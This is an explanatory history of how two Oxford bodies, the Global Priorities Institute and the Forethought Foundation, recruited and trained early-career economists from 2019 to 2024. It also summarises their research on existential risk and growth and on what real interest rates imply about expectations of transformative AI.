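# How the Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation drew young economists into global priorities research, 2019 to 2024

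## Why two Oxford bodies set out to recruit economists

Global priorities research is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to use limited resources to do the most good. Two organisations in Oxford promoted it. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford from 2018 to July 2025. The philosopher William MacAskill and Laura Pomarius announced the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research in late 2018, and it funded academics inside and outside Oxford until 2024. Both organisations had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others using evidence and reasoning. Between 2019 and 2024 they paid, supervised and taught early-career economists, hoping that some would go on to research the long-run future, existential risk and artificial intelligence (AI).

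Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-run future should weigh heavily, or most, in deciding how to do good. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermists have reason to care about it because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

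GPI settled on longtermism as its main focus in its first full academic year. Its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, and MacAskill defended a strong version in one of the institute's first working papers. According to the summary in GPI's 2018–19 report, strong longtermism holds that in a wide class of decisions the best option "ex ante" (judged on what one can know beforehand) belongs to a fairly small set of options whose effects on the very long run are best. If that is right, a decision-maker can often ignore the short run. Other early GPI papers tested or attacked the idea. One examined the objection that far-future effects may be close to impossible to predict. Another argued that even if the best options are those with the best far-future effects, it does not follow that people are obliged to choose them.

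This argument concerns economists because it depends on how one weighs benefits at different dates. Economists usually discount later benefits, and part of the discount may be pure time preference, which counts a benefit for less merely because it comes later. Small differences in the rate have large effects over long periods. At a pure rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit 200 years away counts for about a seventh of the same benefit today; at 3 per cent it counts for less than a three-hundredth. Philosophers can ask whether any positive rate is defensible, as a GPI paper did in 2019, but working out what a given rate implies for saving, growth or spending on safety takes economic models. The argument also raises empirical questions. In 2021 GPI planned a programme of long-range forecasting, partly because better forecasts would help in judging the objection that nobody knows enough about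 the far future to act on it. GPI expected the programme's researchers to be mainly economists.

### How the two bodies divided the work

GPI brought PhD students, postdocs and new faculty to Oxford through its Early Career Conference Programme, a summer research visit that ended in a conference where each visitor presented a project. The Forethought Foundation described its main mission as complementing GPI by supporting academics wherever they worked. It did this mainly through the Global Priorities Fellowship, which paid graduate students in philosophy and economics £5,000 a year. Fellows could also attend a yearly event in Oxford and apply for full funding of their degrees. The foundation offered to support research that defended or criticised longtermism, so, at least on paper, applicants did not have to accept the view to qualify.

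In practice the two were hard to tell apart. The foundation undertook to improve visitors' experience at GPI, save GPI's staff time and advise on its strategy. By late 2021 they shared a building, Trajan House, with the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, another Oxford research group. The foundation had started as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, with a plan to become an independent charity in 2019, but apparently it never did. The *Forethought Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes it as part of the Centre.

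There is no known record of a separately named economics fellowship at the foundation. It supported young economists through places in the Global Priorities Fellowship and, in 2022, by sponsoring an Oxford summer course by Philip Trammell, "Topics in Economic Theory and Global Prioritization". Trammell had been the foundation's research fellow in economics since its launch. GPI did set aside some money for economics. It awarded a doctoral scholarship in the subject in 2020–21, alongside one in philosophy, and ran a predoctoral programme for people preparing to apply for economics PhDs.

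### The shortage of economists

In 2018–19 every GPI researcher who had finished a PhD was a philosopher. The institute acknowledged that this showed in its output, then 13 working papers. Some of these covered topics that economists also study, such as discounting and bargaining, but treated them as problems in ethics.

The gap came from a lack of candidates, not a lack of money. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had agreed in February 2018 to pay for three early-career fellows at GPI "with expertise in philosophy or economics", so an economist could have had one of the posts. GPI wrote in its 2018–19 report that it wanted to hire at every level of seniority, as fast as talent and its own capacity allowed, and that it was particularly keen to build an economics team. But few economists worked on these questions, and a search among established researchers could not turn up many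 more.

This explains the interest in people at the start of their careers. GPI reported that younger researchers in both disciplines were the most enthusiastic, and it counted its workshops and summer visits as ways of building a "hiring pipeline". The visits were also meant to change what people studied, and participants worked closely with a GPI researcher, often on a project unrelated to their earlier work. Besides hiring, GPI wanted academics at other universities to produce more global priorities research. The two aims need different tests, because an economist who spent a summer in Oxford, went home and wrote a good paper on catastrophic risk would add to that research without helping GPI find staff.

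GPI's first two full-time postdocs in economics, Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick, arrived in autumn 2020, more than two years after the institute opened. GPI was still hiring more philosophers than economists. Two philosophers also joined that autumn, and that season's hiring round led to three more contracts, all in philosophy.

The Global Priorities Institute came closer to parity between economists and philosophers in its outreach than in its hiring. In its 2020–21 report, it counted 61 outside economists and 118 outside philosophers at its three workshops that year, of whom 23 economists and 25 philosophers gave presentations. Economists were about a third of the outside participants but nearly half of the outside presenters, either because the organisers favoured them or because those who came had more to present. External authors contributed four papers in each field to the institute's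 working paper series, and the institute traced several of the eight fairly directly to its contacts with the authors, for example as visitors.

Greaves's successor as director, Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto, was an economist. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt wrote of wanting to "further develop the economics side", which had so far kept largely to theory. Vivalt thought that many economists interested in global priorities came from applied fields such as development economics, and that GPI had not made enough use of them. Vivalt planned to do more empirical work, for instance on forecasting and on getting policymakers to use evidence, and to build a loose network of economists at other universities. Work on AI was only a possibility, and GPI was looking into whether its economists and philosophers could contribute anything useful.

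### Who paid

MacAskill and Pomarius set out to raise £1.5 million for the foundation's first two full years, 2019 and 2020, and had £450,000 in hand at the launch. They expected to spend between £1.12 million and £1.47 million:

| Planned item, 2019 and 2020 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fellowships, small research grants, PhD scholarships and other programmes | £650,000 to £1 million |
| Staff and contractors | £300,000 |
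| Office, travel, software and training | £170,000 |

The foundation planned to spend well over half the money on programmes, mostly for people outside the organisation. It also planned to recommend projects to donors, who would fund larger research grants on top of this budget. Actual spending may have differed.

GPI was much bigger. By the end of its first full academic year it had received £2.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors. Open Philanthropy kept supporting GPI until at least October 2023, and the awards it lists total about $17.6 million.

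| Date of award | Amount in dollars | Amount in pounds | Term, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, supplemented August 2019 | $3,112,969 | £2,410,953 | five years |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | | |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | £2,391,333 | four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | £2,005,206 | two years |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | £2,065,000 | |
| October 2023 (two grants) | $3,078,461 | £2,395,000 | |

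The purpose of the grants changed over these years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* grant page, the 2018 award was for the three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's funds, records on its own *Global Priorities Institute* page that the April 2020 award was for more early-career fellows in philosophy or economics. It classed the 2021 grant under enlarging the community of researchers on humanity's long-run future, and support from August 2022 as work on global catastrophic risks. According to the Good Ventures notice of February 2023 and Open Philanthropy's description of the October awards, the money was for operational costs.

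Open Philanthropy also gave the Forethought Foundation £278,488 (about $348,993), roughly a fiftieth of what it gave GPI. The grant page is undated, but it refers to global catastrophic risks in the same wording as the GPI grants from August 2022 onwards. None of these figures separates economists from philosophers, or summer visitors from permanent staff, so they can't be used to calculate the cost per economist recruited.

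### From the first summer visits to closure

GPI first ran the Early Career Conference Programme in 2018. That December, the foundation took its first applications for the Global Priorities Fellowship, for awards starting in 2019. During the pandemic, GPI moved its workshops online and hosted senior visitors remotely. It found that online events were easier and cheaper for outsiders to join. The summer programme ran for four weeks in June 2021, whereas visits in 2019 had lasted up to about eight weeks.

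The two bodies took joint applications for 2022 and merged their programmes into the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship in 2023. According to the Global Priorities Institute, it provided a four-week visit with a supervisor and the foundation paid the stipend. Trammell taught the Oxford summer course in both years.

There was no fellowship programme in 2024. Money was tighter than before, but GPI's leadership gave other reasons. The programme took up much of researchers' time in a single season, which made it hard to compensate for. The leadership had also concluded that the few best participants accounted for far more of the benefit than the average one. Since an economics PhD commonly lasts six years, an occasional programme with a higher bar for entry could still reach most of the strongest students during their studies. This is a reasonable argument for a selective programme, but it depends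 on the selectors being able to recognise the best participants in advance.

GPI announced that the next round would run from 15 June to 10 July 2025, but it probably never took place. There is no known record of a 2025 cohort. GPI's own page gave inconsistent dates for applications to open, with autumn or winter 2024 in one line and a year later in another, by which time the institute no longer existed. The stipends were to come from the Forethought Foundation, subject to confirmation, but MacAskill dates the end of the foundation to 2024 in *Nonprofits*, a page on his personal website.

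GPI itself gave few outward signs of winding down that year. In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (2024) replaced its single research agenda for philosophy and economics with separate agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. By then it had only a small economics team and relied on academics at other universities for most of the economics research it encouraged. Working with outside academics had originally been the foundation's role. GPI closed eight months after it released the new agendas.

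The Global Priorities Institute gave no reason for this on its farewell page, and none has surfaced elsewhere. The four-year grant of June 2021 would have run out at about the same time, but that is weak evidence of a financial cause because Open Philanthropy was never the only funder.

The organisation now called Forethought is a different body from the old foundation, despite the shared name and MacAskill's part in both. Forethought describes itself as a new team and project dating from mid-2024, which its founders built out of the old foundation to get operations started. It studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. It intends to stay small and hire from the few researchers with the best records on such questions, whereas the foundation spread modest stipends among students.

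GPI's philosophical work has a clearer successor than its economics. The London School of Economics has set up a Global Priorities Research Group under Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher formerly at GPI. LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* advertised two postdoctoral posts, each funded for four years. Candidates needed a doctorate in philosophy or another relevant discipline, so economists could apply, but the group's stated mission is philosophical research.

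## How economists were chosen, supervised and taught

Young economists could spend part of a summer doing research at GPI, receive a stipend at their own university or, from 2022, attend two weeks of lectures in Oxford. Some people took part in more than one programme.

### The summer research visit

GPI's Early Career Conference Programme was first called the Summer Research Visitor Programme. According to GPI's *Call for Applications* for summer 2019, candidates had to send a CV, two or three academic references, a statement of their interest in the field and a research proposal of up to one page. The proposal could be a detailed plan or a brief note of which parts of GPI's research agenda appealed to them, and GPI promised not to penalise anyone for being vague. Candidates with a definite plan also had to say how willing they were to work on something that interested GPI more.

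GPI judged applications mainly on academic excellence and potential for good research on its themes. It expected successful applicants to work at or above the level of a strong graduate student in a top-ranked programme. Knowledge of effective altruism was an advantage, but GPI was happy to help people with little background develop their ideas. This suited economics, where few students had worked on such questions before. Even so, GPI reported in late 2018 that it had filled all the philosophers' places for the following summer but still had some for economists.

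In 2019 visitors could continue earlier work, including a thesis. By 2022 the Global Priorities Institute particularly encouraged new projects. The one-page proposal still didn't need an original argument, but it had to name at least one topic and explain why the applicant thought it especially valuable to work on. The preference for new work fits the aim of changing what people studied, since an economist who spent the month on an existing thesis chapter could leave with the same research plans. But four weeks is little time to start a project in economics, where a single paper often takes years.

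Each participant had a supervisor from GPI's research team. This was a weak point for economists at first, because in 2019 the team had no economist with a PhD. The economists who came that summer probably relied on philosophers, doctoral students and visiting academics. Those who came in 2022 could also turn to two more senior economists, Antony Millner and Julian Jamison, and to outside visitors.

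Participants commented on one another's projects during the stay, attended a two-day workshop and presented their own work at the closing conference. GPI usually gave a prize for the best paper, and awarded the one for the 2021 programme to Fikri Pitsuwan for "Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk".

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) hosted 14 people in summer 2019, for up to about eight weeks each. In 2021, according to GPI, 26 people took part for four weeks. Both figures combine economists and philosophers. If everyone in 2019 had stayed eight weeks, their visits would have totalled 112 person-weeks, compared with 104 in 2021, so GPI may have reached nearly twice as many people in about the same total time. Visitors who stayed the full eight weeks in 2019 had twice as long to get a project going as the 2021 participants.

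### The stipend and the 2023 merger

The Global Priorities Fellowship was less demanding. In its first call, *Global Priorities Fellowship*, published in November 2018, the Forethought Foundation invited applications from full-time master's and PhD students anywhere in the world, with or without experience of global priorities research. Fellows could extend the £5,000 a year until the end of their degree through what the foundation called a simple process. The foundation encouraged them to spend the money on research costs such as conference fees and computers. Besides the yearly event in Oxford, it offered them sessions with a productivity coach and "a good chance" of winning full PhD funding.

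By 2022 the terms were tighter, with a one-year stipend that fellows could apply to renew for a second year. Early-career postdocs could join but received no stipend. Everyone accepted for GPI's summer programme became a fellow unless they opted out. Students who wanted only the fellowship sent a writing sample instead of a research proposal, and the published terms did not require them to produce a paper. The 2022 fellows therefore included people who spent June in Oxford with a supervisor and people who may have done little more than receive money and attend an event.

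The 2023 merger ended that division. Under the Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship*, every fellow spent 12 June to 7 July in Oxford, and graduate students still received the stipend. Master's students, who had been ineligible for the summer visit in 2022, could now take part. GPI also required less work by the end of the month, when fellows had only to have developed a research proposal and presented it at a closing workshop. They could then choose to carry out the research over the following year, meeting their supervisor at some point. Those who finished could present their results at GPI's workshop the next June, and GPI would give a prize for the best paper.

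GPI planned a reunion for the same week, where fellows could see what the others had done and meet the next cohort. This timetable was more realistic for economists than expecting a finished project in four weeks, and the reunion gave GPI a chance to find out who had continued. But there was no programme in 2024, so the 2023 fellows had no new cohort to meet.

Fellows in the merged programme also had a common reading list, an early version of *Fundamentals of Global Priorities Research in Economics*, which opens with a session on ethical theory and includes prompts for individual reflection and group discussion. For the planned 2025 round, the Global Priorities Institute wanted one page that gave two or three ideas and explained why each was important. It expected the ideas to be "very rough".

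After the programme, contact with GPI depended partly on invitation. Owen Clifton, a philosopher and 2022 fellow, was one of only a couple of former fellows whom GPI invited back as visitors for summer term 2023, according to Queen's University's *Owen Clifton awarded visitorship Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute*.

### The Oxford summer course

Philip Trammell was a doctoral student in economics when he proposed the course in *2-week summer course in "economic theory and global prioritization"* (2021). He suggested teaching 10 to 25 students useful topics that ordinary economics degrees often leave out, including growth theory, the timing of philanthropy, investing for social impact and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. The *Growth Theory Reading List*, which follows the structure of the course's first week,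 grew out of a reading group that Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner ran at GPI in spring 2021.

Trammell also wanted to warn students about dead ends. A few well-known papers, including one that the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck published in 2015, work out how much a society should pay to avoid catastrophes. Extending them to human extinction is harder than it looks, because they rely on a mathematical shortcut that works only for proportional losses, such as a disaster that removes a fifth of everyone's consumption. Extinction also removes the people, and Trammell found that the right response to it differs in many important ways that the shortcut can't handle. About half a dozen economics students in effective altruism, including Trammell, had tried to extend the papers and given up. An experienced teacher can explain this in a few minutes and save months of work for a student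 who would have no easy way of finding it out alone.

The first course ran from 20 August to 2 September 2022. Each teaching day had two 90-minute lectures. The opening weekend covered background in philosophy and mathematics, the first full week covered macroeconomic theory and the second covered microeconomic theory. Every lecture after the first day came with ungraded exercises, and from the first Monday onwards Trammell began each teaching day by going over the previous exercises for an hour. Attendees could stay for a third week, with no timetable, to discuss research ideas and meet people in Oxford.

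Trammell received 179 applications and accepted 46, or 26 per cent. Of these, 34 people attended at least part of the course:

| Background of those who attended in 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Assistant professor of economics | 1 |
| In, or about to begin, an economics doctorate | 16 |
| In, about to begin or just out of an economics master's degree | 3 |
| Predoctoral research or research assistance in economics | 6 |
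| Economics undergraduates or recent graduates | 6 |
| No economics degree | 2 |

Trammell advertised the course equally to advanced undergraduates and new graduate students. When he saw from the applications that graduate students would fill most of the places, he wrote the lectures at their level, which he later called "a bit of an unfair bait and switch". Some undergraduates struggled, though others got a lot out of the course.

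Twenty-four attendees answered a feedback survey, and all were at least weakly satisfied. They most enjoyed meeting people with similar interests and least enjoyed the exercises. Some exercises contained errors that made them impossible to solve, and others took too long. Most people soon stopped trying, so anyone who still wanted to work in the evening had to miss the socialising. Respondents split about evenly on whether the course should stay roughly as it was or cover less, take longer, or both.

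Two of the 24 would not have recommended the course to people like themselves. One, an environmental economics student who left after the first week, said it had been mostly a "survey of results" with little exposure to current research or its methods.

For 2023, Trammell planned to correct the exercises and make them easier, and considered grading them or having study groups compete for the best scores. He meant to cut 5 to 10 per cent of the slides, add a break to each lecture and advertise the course more clearly as graduate-level. He planned two lectures on AI and growth, replacing one on quadratic funding, a scheme for matching donations to public goods. He also wanted more social events and sessions on research ideas in the optional week. Several people had missed the 2022 course because it clashed with the start of term or with pre-PhD mathematics classes, so he moved the dates forward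 by about a week.

### Research time or lectures

Trammell concluded from the feedback that people in effective altruism should organise more structured courses and rely less on reading groups and summer research fellowships. He argued that a course can teach the complicated tools students need before they can do their own research. This is particularly true in economics. *An introduction to global priorities research for economists*, a syllabus for private study, points out that a philosophy student can easily find the main texts and possible supervisors, whereas the relevant economics is scattered across many subfields. A student who has never studied growth theory is unlikely to write a good model of AI and growth in four weeks, even with no other commitments.

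Lectures also take less staff time per student. One main teacher, with some guest speakers, taught 34 people in two weeks, while the summer visit needed a supervisor for each participant.

But the survey is weak evidence that the structure itself helped. Attendees most liked one another's company, which a research visit or even a retreat could have provided, and least liked the exercises, the most structured part of the course. Nobody compared similar students in the two formats. The syllabus also depended heavily on Trammell, who chose topics partly because he happened to know about them.

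A supervisor who has watched an economist choose a question and try to answer it can judge that person's promise far better than a lecturer can. This mattered to GPI because it wanted to use its visits to find future staff. Visits also give economists practice in choosing a topic, which lectures don't. Lectures are probably most useful just before a doctorate or early in one, and supervised research once a student has learned the necessary methods and is looking for a project.

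The fellowship and the course became more alike in 2023, when GPI added common reading to the fellowship and Trammell planned to add research sessions to the course. The foundation did not run the course in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's later course, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, also lasted two weeks and was mainly for economics graduate students, but it had a narrower subject, AI and growth.

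### Who became a fellow

The foundation published biographies of its 2022 fellows and of the 2019 fellows who returned for 2020. It listed the people who first joined in 2020 on a separate page, but no copy of that page has come to light, and there are no known lists for 2021 or 2023. The biographies in the Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* list for 2022, and in the Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* list for 2019, give these totals:

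| Main field | 2019 fellows who returned | 2022 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 8 | 16 |
| Partly economics | 2 | 3 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 15 |
| Politics, psychology or law | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 37 |

Three members of the 2022 cohort were borderline cases as economists. Kadeem Noray was on the economics track of a public policy doctorate, Kiran Chawla was building welfare models for climate policy as part of a joint law degree and PhD, and Tom Harris was taking a master's in data, economics and development policy. If they are counted, the cohort included 19 economists, just over half its members.

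Five of the 19 mentioned growth, AI or existential risk, though four is probably the fairer count, because Caleb Maresca used AI to manage investments and did not study its effects on the economy. Nicholas Emery-Xu studied how machine learning affects growth, and the risks of competition over technology. Fergus McCormack listed AI, growth and existential risk among his interests, and was the only economist to name existential risk. Basil Halperin listed long-run growth, and Eric Donald was working on how taxes should respond to automation. Seven of the 19 listed development economics as an interest, which supports Eva Vivalt's view that many economists came to global priorities research from applied fields.

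GPI wanted able people who might change direction, and an open-minded labour or development economist fit that description, so these numbers don't show that the selectors chose badly. The biographies are most useful as a baseline for comparison with later work.

Two of the ten economists on the 2019 list were only partly economists. Brian Jabarian had moved from a philosophy doctorate towards behavioural economics, and Danny Bressler's PhD in sustainable development included training in economics. Only Bressler mentioned catastrophic risks, and none of the ten mentioned AI. Four others referred to the long term in some way, including Trammell, who was studying charitable trusts that would grow for centuries before spending their money.

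The 2019 list covers only fellows who came back, so it may leave out part of that year's intake. At the Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, held with the foundation in July 2019, returning fellows gave ten of the 14 talks in the parallel sessions. Some of the other four speakers may have been fellows who did not return. One of those four, Lewis Ho, presented a model of when to begin research on AI safety, so one missing name could change the count for AI. Short biographies can also understate people's interests. Maximilian Negele's did not mention AI, but his talk was partly about the moral status of machine minds.

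### Gender and under-represented groups

Women made up 25 per cent of applicants to the 2022 summer course (45 women), 20 per cent of those accepted (9) and 15 per cent of those who attended (5). Trammell noticed how few women had applied and tried not to reject any unfairly. He accepted 20 per cent of the women and about 28 per cent of the other applicants, a gap that two or three more places for women would have closed. Five of the nine women he accepted attended, compared with 29 of the 37 others. The numbers are too small to show bias at either stage, but most of the imbalance was already present among the applicants.

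Some attendees told Trammell that the shortage of women and non-white people had put them off. More found the lectures and conversations hard to follow without a background in economics, mathematics, philosophy and effective altruism. For 2023, he planned to ask Magnify Mentoring, and effective altruism groups outside North America, Europe and Australia, to encourage their members to apply. He also planned to remind people to avoid or explain jargon.

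GPI had the same problem and described its community as heavily white and male. It worried that this would discourage other people from joining and so keep the imbalance going. In 2020–21 it set targets for the share of women in its outside workshops and visitor programmes, somewhat above their share in economics and philosophy generally. It met most of them but gave no figures. Such targets can still leave women well short of half, because both fields have far more men.

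In June 2023 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) held a separate four-day event for students, the *Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research (OSW-GPR)*. It was open to women, people of colour, first-generation students, people from the Global South, disabled people and members of other under-represented groups. GPI chose participants on academic merit and potential as well as membership of such a group. It offered one-to-one coaching on careers and research and covered travel, accommodation and visa costs, with extra money available for people in financial hardship. Participants also attended GPI's main research workshop that week. The event fell during the four-week Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship, so they could meet the current fellows before deciding whether to apply for the fellowship.

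## What the economists wrote on growth, existential risk and AI

### Faster growth and total risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, began "Existential risk and growth" in summer 2019 as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, not as a GPI visitor. Philip Trammell, the Forethought Foundation's research fellow in economics, supervised him. In a September draft, Aschenbrenner (2019) thanked Trammell for "generous mentorship", and the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism for their support. GPI published the next version as a working paper (Aschenbrenner, 2020).

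Trammell joined Aschenbrenner as co-author of the rewritten paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They thanked people who had attended GPI's workshops and seminars, and named Danny Bressler, a 2019 Global Priorities Fellow, as one of three people who had suggested the idea. They credited Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism for support. They did not name the Forethought Foundation or its fellowship, though the foundation was apparently part of the Centre, so the credit may cover it. The paper is stronger evidence for the value of a good supervisor than for the value of either programme.

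In the original model, workers and scientists divide their time between work on consumption and work on safety. Consumption raises the hazard rate, the yearly probability of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, and safety work lowers it. The outcome depends on how doubling both affects the hazard rate. If doubling both lowers the rate, growth drives it towards zero even if society never devotes a larger share of its effort to safety. If it raises the rate moderately, the rate may climb at first and then fall as a richer society moves people into safety work. If it raises the rate steeply and new ideas quickly become harder to find, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

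The rewrite starts from a simpler model, in which each level of technology has its own hazard rate. Some inventions, such as methods for engineering viruses, raise that rate, while others, such as vaccines, lower it. If X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time, the probability of lasting survival is e^−X. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting survival only if X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to eventually fall towards zero.

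Suppose a society has to pass through a dangerous stage, with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and is safe afterwards. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to about 4.9 per cent. If progress stops halfway through, the society never leaves the dangerous stage, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 63 per cent after 1,000 years and keeps rising towards certainty.

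Faster growth can still raise the hazard rate in the short run, because dangerous technologies arrive sooner. In this model it does not increase total risk, since society would have encountered the same technologies anyway and now spends less time at each level of technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that advanced technology could become safe because richer societies spend more on safety. In their fuller model, new technology always adds danger unless policy intervenes, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up to reduce it. A poor society accepts the risk because extra consumption matters a great deal to its people. As they grow richer, an extra pound matters less and staying alive is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of what the economy could produce. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential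 risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists find between income and pollution. This can happen even if the planner doesn't care much about the distant future.

In the model, however, lasting survival is possible only if the value of an extra pound more than halves each time consumption doubles. For their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed that this value falls by nearly two-thirds, that growth is 2 per cent a year and that the hazard rate today is about 0.1 per cent. The chance of lasting survival from now on is then about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, but only because they chose some of the inputs to produce a clear picture, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast when the danger will pass.

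### When faster growth does not help

These results depend on danger coming from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals. Developing something new can also be dangerous, as with a frontier virology experiment or an AI with unknown effects. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If a society runs the same experiments in half the time and each is as risky as before, the hazard rate doubles but lasts half as long, so the total hazard stays the same. If rushing makes the experiments more dangerous, so that doubling the speed quadruples the hazard rate, the total hazard doubles. If all risk were transition risk, stopping development for good would be safest.

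Spending on safety can offset some of the danger of moving faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that once a society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration may lower transition risk even if it makes experiments somewhat more dangerous. But they warn that their equation overstates this effect, because it assumes that each safety measure protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases fits that assumption, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory has to buy its own.

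The argument also assumes that all relevant technologies speed up together, so it does not show that faster AI progress is safe if safety research continues at its old pace. It further requires governments to respond as technology advances. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of technology, and faster growth reduces the chance of long-term survival from a positive number to zero.

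Critics of the 2019 draft raised some of these problems early. On the EA Forum, one commenter on Aschenbrenner's post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that the graphs covered hundreds of years, whereas people worried about AI usually think in decades. Over the first 100 years, faster growth seemed to increase the risk. If AI settles humanity's fate within that time, the later gains in safety would come too late. Another commenter quoted Carl Shulman, who argued that fear of losing to a rival can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are.

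David Thorstad, a philosopher at GPI, objected that the original model made consumption the source of risk. According to a forum summary of his *High risk, low reward*, he thought technology was the more plausible source of the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made technology the source in their rewrite and believe this answers his objection. It does so only if policy can still reduce the danger of a technology once people know how to make it.

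The effect of stopping growth therefore depends largely on how much of today's risk comes from things that already exist. One commenter in the forum discussion guessed that most of it does, so stopping growth might lower the hazard rate only from 1 per cent a century to 0.8 per cent. Nobody has measured this split, and it could be very different for AI.

In the newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business blog 2PM, they add that this rate may be finite if rapid experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. 2PM goes too far in taking the paper to mean that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. If the safest rate is positive, permanent stagnation is a mistake,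 but progress today could still be faster than that rate. AI is an especially hard case for the argument, because its progress is uneven, its developers compete and much of the danger may come from building new systems.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used some of the same economics to ask whether investors expect transformative AI, beginning with a forum post, *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The title refers to artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices reflect the available information. They argued that if transformative AI were close, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, because people would have less reason to save whether they expected AI to make them rich or to kill them, and borrowers would have to offer more to attract lenders. Since long-term real rates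 were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

This work has a clear link to a programme, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thanked Trammell and participants at "ETGP 2022", evidently the Oxford summer course, for conversations and feedback in a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). The forum post had appeared about four months after the course ended. Halperin was also a 2022 Global Priorities Fellow, and Mazlish gave GPI as one of his affiliations, but the three did not mention the fellowship. Their funding came from an MIT fund and the Institute for Humane Studies. The idea may not have started in Oxford. In a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin traced their interest to debates with friends in San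 Francisco.

The basic formula is a standard one in economics:

real interest rate = impatience + hazard rate + growth ÷ willingness to shift consumption over time

Impatience is another name for pure time preference. Willingness to shift consumption is how readily people will spend less now to spend more later. If it is low, people who expect to be richer want to enjoy some of that wealth immediately, so it takes a higher interest rate to make them wait. The table uses an impatience of 1 per cent a year.

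| What everyone expects | Hazard rate | Growth | Real rate if willingness is 1 | Real rate if willingness is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Ordinary growth with a high extinction risk | 5% | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Explosive growth from AI | 0% | 30% | 31% | 61% |

Chow and colleagues use 30 per cent growth as their benchmark for transformative AI that does what people want, but real investors' uncertainty weakens the test. Suppose growth is 2 per cent now and investors see a 10 per cent chance that it will jump to 30 per cent in 20 years. With a willingness to shift consumption over time of 1, the 30-year real rate would rise only from 3 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, because a bond's price averages over possible futures and the ordinary future contributes most of that average. If investors saw a 50 per cent chance of the jump, the rate would be about 5.1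 per cent. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors do not think transformative AI is likely soon, but they could still see a modest chance of it.

As evidence that expected growth affects interest rates, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. The researchers acknowledged that these were only correlations and that the observations overlapped. They found similar results using changes in growth forecasts, patents as a source of unexpected news about growth, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

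The paper is now titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. According to Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, the 2026 version reports that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship. The new evidence supports the direction of the effect for ordinary growth. No country in the data has grown at anything like 30 per cent a year, so estimates of the effect's size under transformative AI still rely on theory.

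### Can investors profit from the bet?

A common objection is that investors who expect transformative AI have no way to profit from it, because they would be dead if AI killed everyone and would have little use for extra money if it made everyone rich. Prices might then stay wrong even though some investors know better.

The reply follows from Chow and colleagues' explanation of why rates would rise. People who expect extinction or great wealth want to save less and borrow more now. They gain by spending the money before AI arrives, so they never need to collect on a bet. An investor can also bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as other investors share the forecast, perhaps years before AI changes the economy.

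This is a good answer in principle, but few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at near the government's rate. A bet against bonds can lose money for years before other investors agree with it, and those who run out of cash have to abandon it. If only a small group expects transformative AI, it may be unable to move a market as large as the US government debt market.

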